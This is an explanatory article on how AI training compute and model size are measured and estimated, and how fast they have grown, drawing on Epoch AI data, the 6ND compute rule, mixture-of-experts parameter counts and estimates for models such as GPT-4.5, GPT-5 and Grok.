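# The growth of AI training compute and model size: what it shows and why its pace matters

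## What is counted when AI training is said to grow

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce one AI model. Model size is the number of adjustable values that the finished model stores. Researchers use these as their main measures of scale, partly because bigger training runs have tended to produce better models, and partly because outsiders can often work out both from a few published facts. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI models, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

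### The units

A language model is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and training sets their values. Text enters the chain as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The training text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. This ratio depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Figures in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) imply that the same French text produces about 19% more tokens with Alibaba's Qwen 3 tokenizer than with Arcee AI's. Token counts from different developers are therefore roughly but not exactly comparable.

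One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Compute totals are measured in FLOP and chip speeds in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse in print. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling the gaps in its database, counts every operation the same regardless of the precision of the numbers. An operation on coarsely rounded numbers therefore counts as much as a more demanding one on finely rounded numbers.

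*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta's Llama team, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and improve particular skills. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. The model makes attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a recent version of this, in which the company uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Inference means running a trained model. It happens whenever a user asks a question, and also during reinforcement learning, when the model generates its attempts.

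### Six operations per parameter per token

A model layer that turns a list of *n* numbers into a list of *m* numbers holds *n* × *m* parameters. For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The forward pass repeats this process through all the layers and ends in a prediction of the next token.

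Training then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and works back through the layers in reverse order. At each layer this backward pass calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, which determines the adjustment to make. It also calculates how the error would change if each number entering the layer changed, because the layer before needs that for its own adjustment. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass did. That makes 4 FLOP per parameter on the way back and 6 in total, the count that OpenAI's researchers set out in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Hence the rule

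C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters that each token uses, and D the number of training tokens.

In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. If such a model has 400 billion parameters, the forward pass takes 2 × 400 billion = 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹², for a total of 2.4 × 10¹². Training it on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 2.4 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is very close to this example, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model, which matches the figure Meta reports.

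*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token reproduces both figures to the third digit, so they were very likely calculated with it and are weak evidence that the rule is accurate. An estimate based on hardware is a more independent check. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. That chip can do 125 trillion FLOP per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed. At 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI still prefers to count operations where it can, because the percentage of peak speed achieved is usually a guess.

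The 6ND rule is an approximation with a few known sources of error. One is that it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the context, the text the model processes at once, gets longer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it adds to the 6ND estimate a share equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. For a model 1,600 numbers wide with a context of 1,024 tokens, that share is about 5%. With a context of a million tokens, the same model would use about 50 times as much compute for attention as for everything else. Pretraining mostly uses short contexts (Llama 3 used 8,000 tokens), so the omission makes little difference there. Some researchers include attention anyway. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), for example, keeps the factor of 6 and adds a term for sequence length.

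Some designs, called looped models, also run each token through the same parameters more than once. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies these models and uses a compute formula that counts passes as well as parameters. A block that runs eight times forward and four times backward requires 2 × 8 + 4 × 4 = 32 FLOP per parameter per token.

Inference needs only the forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It therefore matches the compute used in pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is 45 trillion in the worked example. Reinforcement learning uses 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token of an attempt and 6 more to learn from it. It is hard to establish how much compute developers now use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in a newsletter that carries its writers' own views,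 says public data on post-training compute are too sparse to establish a growth trend. Most published totals, including Llama 3's, cover only pretraining.

### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, N is the size of the model, but most large models with published designs are no longer dense. In a mixture of experts, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, a set of smaller sub-networks (the experts) replaces a large block of the model, and a gate sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, but they must stay in memory because the next token may need them. Compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters, while memory depends on the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an early open model with 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active.

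Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, the same as the dense example, but only 13 billion are active for each token. Each of its mixture layers has 256 experts that the gate can choose from, and a token goes to 4 of them, plus one that every token uses. Sirovatka and colleagues trained the model on 17 trillion tokens, which by the rule took 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about 31 times too much. Trinity Large used about one twenty-seventh of the dense model's compute, though it was trained on more text.

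| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, largest | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

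DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model but took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. A trillion-parameter count is therefore weak evidence that a model's training run used a record amount of compute. The same caution applies to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

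Even the active parameter count depends on whether it includes the input embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters without the embedding and 3.75 billion with it, for a model with 31.7 billion in total. Looking up a row in a table takes no arithmetic, so the smaller number is the right one for compute. The difference is 13%, which is trivial next to a thirtyfold error from using the total.

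### Growth factors, doublings and orders of magnitude

Writers express the same growth rate in at least three ways: as a yearly growth factor, in orders of magnitude a year, or as a doubling time. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a yearly growth factor of *g* equals log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 12 months by that number gives the time for a tenfold rise, and multiplying the result by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) gives the doubling time. Fivefold yearly growth, for example, is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, with a tenfold rise about every 17 months and a doubling every 5.2 months.

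| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.18 | 20.5 months | 68 months |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 30 months |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Small disagreements about the yearly growth factor become large over time. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 3,125, while fourfold growth multiplies it by 1,024. Logarithms are also convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. A company that triples its chips and runs each training job twice as long uses six times as much compute, an increase of 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78 orders of magnitude.

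Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since some reference date. This is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the old methods. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute has then grown 15-fold, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude, and doubles about every three months.

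*Algorithmic progress in language models* adds algorithmic progress to a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and its data. Size and data are each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time, as though every parameter and every token counted for a little more each year. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the gain in effective compute is the product of the two factors.

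The efficiency gain is usually called "algorithmic progress", which is slightly misleading because much of the gain may come from better training text. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a model with 8 to 16 billion active parameters performs on a par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion, and partly credits how it selects data. These results come from the company's internal tests, so the size of the gain should be treated with some caution.

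Multiplying growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which may not be true. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern is general, some of the apparent progress in methods comes from using more compute, and nobody can cleanly separate the two factors. The efficiency gain is also much less certain than the growth in compute. The essay's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that range implies that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

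### Three questions about the growth

**Does growth on this scale make AI systems a different kind of learner from people?** The 15 trillion tokens in the worked example are about 11 trillion words, which would take a person roughly 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same performance from fewer examples, which suggests that the amount of data a model needs may depend partly on its size. The title of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper makes a stronger claim, that language models are "few-shot learners", able to pick up a new task from a handful of examples.

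**Which limits on computation and architecture matter?** Epoch AI expects compute, spending and power to keep growing through 2030. DeepSeek's engineers identify a tighter limit inside the model, which is the computation that attention requires over long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens of context, the new model needs only 27% of the computation per token that the company's previous model needed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* places the least emphasis on scale and attributes capability to how a model's layers access earlier text.

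**What does the pace mean for forecasting and strategy?** One reading in Epoch AI's essay is that cheap and easily copied improvements in method let rivals catch up with a leading developer soon after each advance. AI systems might also take over AI research and speed it up drastically. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. The counterargument is that compute would be a bottleneck. If the best new methods help only in larger training runs, software can't advance much faster than the supply of chips, though the Epoch AI essay calls the evidence for this shaky.

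## The record of training compute

All three questions depend on how fast training compute has grown. Nearly all public knowledge about this comes from one source, Epoch AI's database of AI models. The database held over 3,700 models by November 2026, the oldest from 1950, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of research on the subject. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so many figures are estimates, some much more reliable than others.

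### How to estimate a training run

When a developer reports a model's total training compute, as Meta did for Llama 3, Epoch AI copies the figure. Otherwise, Epoch AI's staff calculate the number of operations, where they can, from the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Developers of open models often publish both numbers, while developers of closed models usually publish neither.

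Hardware details are often easier to find, as with ImageGPT. A wrong guess at the share of peak speed, within the usual 30 to 50%, causes an error of less than a factor of two. Other missing details can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single chip but did not state the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

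GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how wide a hardware estimate can be. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% of peak, the low ends of both ranges give

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

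The high ends, at 50% of peak, give 7.0 × 10²⁶, almost eight times as much. The database figure is 2.1 × 10²⁶.

Compute can be estimated from cost instead of from the number of chips and days, because dividing a budget by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, do the reverse and convert FLOP into dollars for two Chinese companies. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15 to 35% of peak speed in pretraining. On those assumptions, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute is uncertain by a factor of nearly five even when the budget is known exactly.

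When nothing else is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. This method overestimates compute for models with better data or training methods. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the argument would be circular. To find large undisclosed training runs, Epoch AI also searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored as well as the weakest models known to have used over 10²⁵ FLOP.

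Each record in the database has one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and how long the model was trained. The 90% range for its true value is therefore 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range is higher than the estimate for any model in the database.

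Errors this large distort the measured growth rate less than they distort individual estimates. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out across many models. A shared error doesn't cancel, but its effect on the annual rate shrinks as the period gets longer. If every recent estimate were three times too high and the early ones were right, a measured growth rate of 5× a year over six years would really be about 4.2×.

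### Growth rates and their samples

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues created the database for their 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip). After 2010, when deep learning became widespread, it doubled about every six months. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others.

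Later data barely changed the estimated growth rate since 2010. Epoch AI now gives 4.4× a year for notable models. *Data on AI Models* defines these as models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost over $1 million to develop. The accompanying statistical results put growth slightly higher, at 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The 428 models in the estimate vary widely, and release date explains only about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of their compute. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar and a small university language model came out five weeks apart in late 2019, but AlphaStar used about two million times as much compute.

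The rate of 5× a year applies to a much narrower group, language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI gives this rate a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year and calculates that the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The sample is small. An earlier version of the analysis, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, used 42 models and found growth of 4.8× a year.

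| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
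| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 680 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

Training compute grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which is within Epoch AI's interval but towards the bottom. The rate depends heavily on which models are compared. Compute rose ninefold in the seven months between Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, equivalent to nearly 50× a year, but Llama 3.1 405B was not the largest model of its time. From Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 3, compute grew 5× a year, the same as the long-run rate.

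The same thing happens earlier in the series. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 1.9 × 10²¹. Compute grew 12× a year between these two systems, but only 3.2× a year between AlphaGo Lee and GPT-3. Epoch AI excludes outlying AlphaGo systems from its trend for frontier models because they distort it. It finds growth of 4× to 5× a year in each of four samples: notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. One or two very large runs are therefore probably not enough evidence that compute has recently started to grow 10× or more a year.

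Ranking models by compute has its own drawback, because it can leave out excellent models. If a developer's new model used less compute than its last one, it may never enter the top five, so it doesn't lower the trend. The trend can therefore continue if only a few companies keep increasing their training compute, even while most others hold theirs steady.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

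Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 into three parts, using the ten largest models at any time.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the three factors multiply. Their product grows about 3.6× a year, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measures directly. The two rates differ because Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and the training duration for others, so the factors' growth rates come from different sets of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3× a year. Developers may also have used their chips more efficiently, with gains of about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have the necessary data, and Epoch AI leaves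 this factor out.

The split changes a little with the sample. Among the top five models, extra chips account for 48% of the growth, and if the series starts in 2017, chip speed rises 1.6× a year. Some of the gain in chip speed probably comes from lower-precision arithmetic, because chips do more operations per second on less precise numbers and Epoch AI counts all operations equally.

Longer training runs are the hardest part of this growth to repeat. At 1.53× a year, a one-month run would grow to more than eight months in five years. Epoch AI finds a slower rate of 1.4× a year for the largest language models since 2020, and thinks that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. With only more and faster chips, training compute would have grown about 2.4× a year.

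### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's figures put the increase at about 106 times for GPT-2, 163 times for GPT-3 and 68 times for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

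Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they learned how to make good use of much more post-training in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute was now at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training had used so little before.

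Epoch AI gives an example with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training give the same performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

This shows that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself to get an even better model. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Post-training at a new scale requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5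 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. These explanations are informed guesses about a private company's decisions, though the basic economics are plausible.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At 5× a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over that period. Some developers trained much larger models, but these weren't always better. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly outperform its best competitors. Using the trend for the largest models to forecast the compute behind the best ones would have given an overestimate of almost 20×.

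### What a training run now includes

Counting post-training now makes a real difference to estimates of a model's training compute, which it didn't when post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it again would double the model's total training compute, so growth this fast can't last much longer than a year before it reaches the limits of the overall budget.

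Public figures for individual models are rare. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. The database lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, so the extra training added about 18% to V3's compute. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only guess that the extra training added between 1% and 30%.

Compute spent on other models is harder to account for. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it's unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4 raise a similar question. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of its latest flagship. A total for 2026 that covers only the final model may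 therefore leave out much more of the work than a total for 2020 did, though this doesn't make the older figures wrong.

### How much research compute goes into final runs

Developers also use a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Final training runs for released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of that total. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread those costs over four years instead, final training runs would make up about 7% of the total.

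Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, and estimated the cost of the final training runs from the FLOP they used.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
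| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the calculation still includes the research that went into them.

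These are shares of money. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because they keep the chips busy while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Still, final runs are a minority of spending at all three companies, so the total compute behind a new model can rise even when its final run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

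### The missing figures for 2026

Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI. The newest entry in its table of notable models with compute figures dates from September 2025. The latest Anthropic model in that table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the latest Gemini model is from February 2024. GPT-5 doesn't appear. The statistical method excludes models without a compute figure, so the recent part of the trend is based on a handful of runs, and xAI trained two of the three largest.

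Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and that seems to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, Axios reports, described its training run as the company's largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on that many chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the hardware was from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation.

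OpenAI gave no FLOP figure or training duration, so Astra's total can only be estimated roughly. A Grace Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them ran at 30 to 50% of that peak for 90 to 165 days, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, the total would be between 5.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would put Astra above Grok 4 but below the 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP that 5× yearly growth from Grok 4 implies for September 2026. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, since the run may have been longer or used more chips, and another company may have trained something larger.

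Spending provides a further check. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that total compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, while each dollar spent on chips bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. These figures imply that compute is growing roughly 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× at OpenAI. Training runs could grow that fast only if they get a constant share of the budget, which also has to pay for experiments and serving customers.

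## The record of model size, disclosed and inferred

Training compute can keep growing while models get smaller, as long as developers train them on enough extra text. This seems to have happened after GPT-4. There is less evidence on size than on compute, because most leading developers have kept their models' sizes secret since about 2023. Outsiders can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't work out from that how many parameters the finished model has.

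### The rise to GPT-4 and the fall after it

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. Two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many, which is growth of 39× a year. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion when it came out in March 2023, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. If the figure is right, growth slowed to about 2.3× a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Even at the slower rate, leading models would have reached about 8 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that they had instead shrunk to roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

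Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. To produce a token, chips have to read the parameters it uses from memory and compute with them, so a larger model is slower or more expensive to run on the same hardware. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour, and found that only a much smaller model could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. He estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

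The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens, and Erdil calculates that a very well-optimised setup might have run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. His conclusion that Sonnet was smaller therefore depends mostly on assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost.

Both estimates also rely on GPT-4o having the same ratio of total to active parameters as GPT-4. Speed and price depend mainly on active parameters, so if OpenAI made GPT-4o sparser, it could have many more than 200 billion parameters in total and still be fast and cheap.

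Open models provide firmer evidence that good models had become smaller. By December 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks. These results show that a model less than a tenth of GPT-4's reported size could beat it, but they don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models that small.

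### Why developers made smaller models

Erdil's main explanation is demand. Developers pay for training once but pay for inference every time someone uses the model, and use grew rapidly after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Replacing a dense model of 400 billion parameters with one of 100 billion saves 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token served. After 100 trillion tokens, the saving is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Meta used to pretrain its largest Llama 3 model. At that volume, it makes sense to train the smaller model on far more text than would be optimal if training were the only cost. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which it trained with much more compute than Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size.

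Some developers have since trained models on far more data than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter usually recommended in 2022. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 language models, lists one with 350 million parameters that its developer trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter.

Developers also learned to train small models with the help of large ones, a method called distillation. In the simplest version, the large model writes training text for the small one. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled, but this is a guess. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic used larger models to train these two, and a record of released models understates the size of the largest models that companies had trained.

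Another explanation is a correction to the scaling laws that developers used to divide compute between parameters and data. The 2020 version favoured very large models trained on relatively little text, while the 2022 version, from the Chinchilla paper, favoured smaller models and more text. A correction like this can reduce model size only once. It also came out a year before GPT-4, so it probably explains less of the fall after GPT-4 than demand does.

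Reasoning models gave developers another reason to prefer small models. If a model writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees, it has to run much faster than a person can read. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the need for speed in reasoning can explain its size only if OpenAI was already planning for reasoning models.

The last explanation is synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. A developer can spend extra compute on producing better tokens while keeping the number of tokens and parameters the same, so training compute rises without any change in model size.

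Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. The jump in demand was unusually fast, and very small models probably can't learn enough, even from excellent data. Better chips also lead to larger models again, since larger models tend to gain more from a larger inference budget. He thought it would be technically possible to serve a model of 100 trillion parameters, at about $3,000 per million output tokens, but that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

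### Sizes since 2025

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. For other models, the record of size depends on developers' remarks and on estimates.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | Published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Undisclosed | Unconfirmed reports |
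| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | Undisclosed | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 400 billion | Undisclosed | Erdil's estimate |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Undisclosed | Elon Musk's statement |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Published |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Published |

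The open models have grown in total size, and Kimi K3, at a reported 2.8 trillion parameters, is larger than any in the table. But it uses 104 billion parameters for each token, fewer than GPT-3 did in 2020. Developers of open models have increased the amount a model can store much more than the arithmetic it does for each token.

The figures for Grok come from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops it. At an investment conference on 14 November 2025, he said in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. He expected Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.

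If the reported sizes are right, xAI followed Grok 4, a very large model, with a much smaller one, roughly as OpenAI seems to have done after GPT-4. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that xAI had finished training Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its production model. That implies about 500 billion for the production model, a sixth of the size Musk gave for Grok 4. In July, the company launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as its smartest model yet and Musk promoted as faster and cheaper than comparable models. Grok 5 had evidently missed its date, so the 6 trillion figure describes a planned model.

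### A claim of 5% growth a year

The market research firm Omdia reports much slower growth than most of these figures show. According to Cyprus Mail, Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models rose more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but have grown only about 5% a year since then (about 28% over five years).

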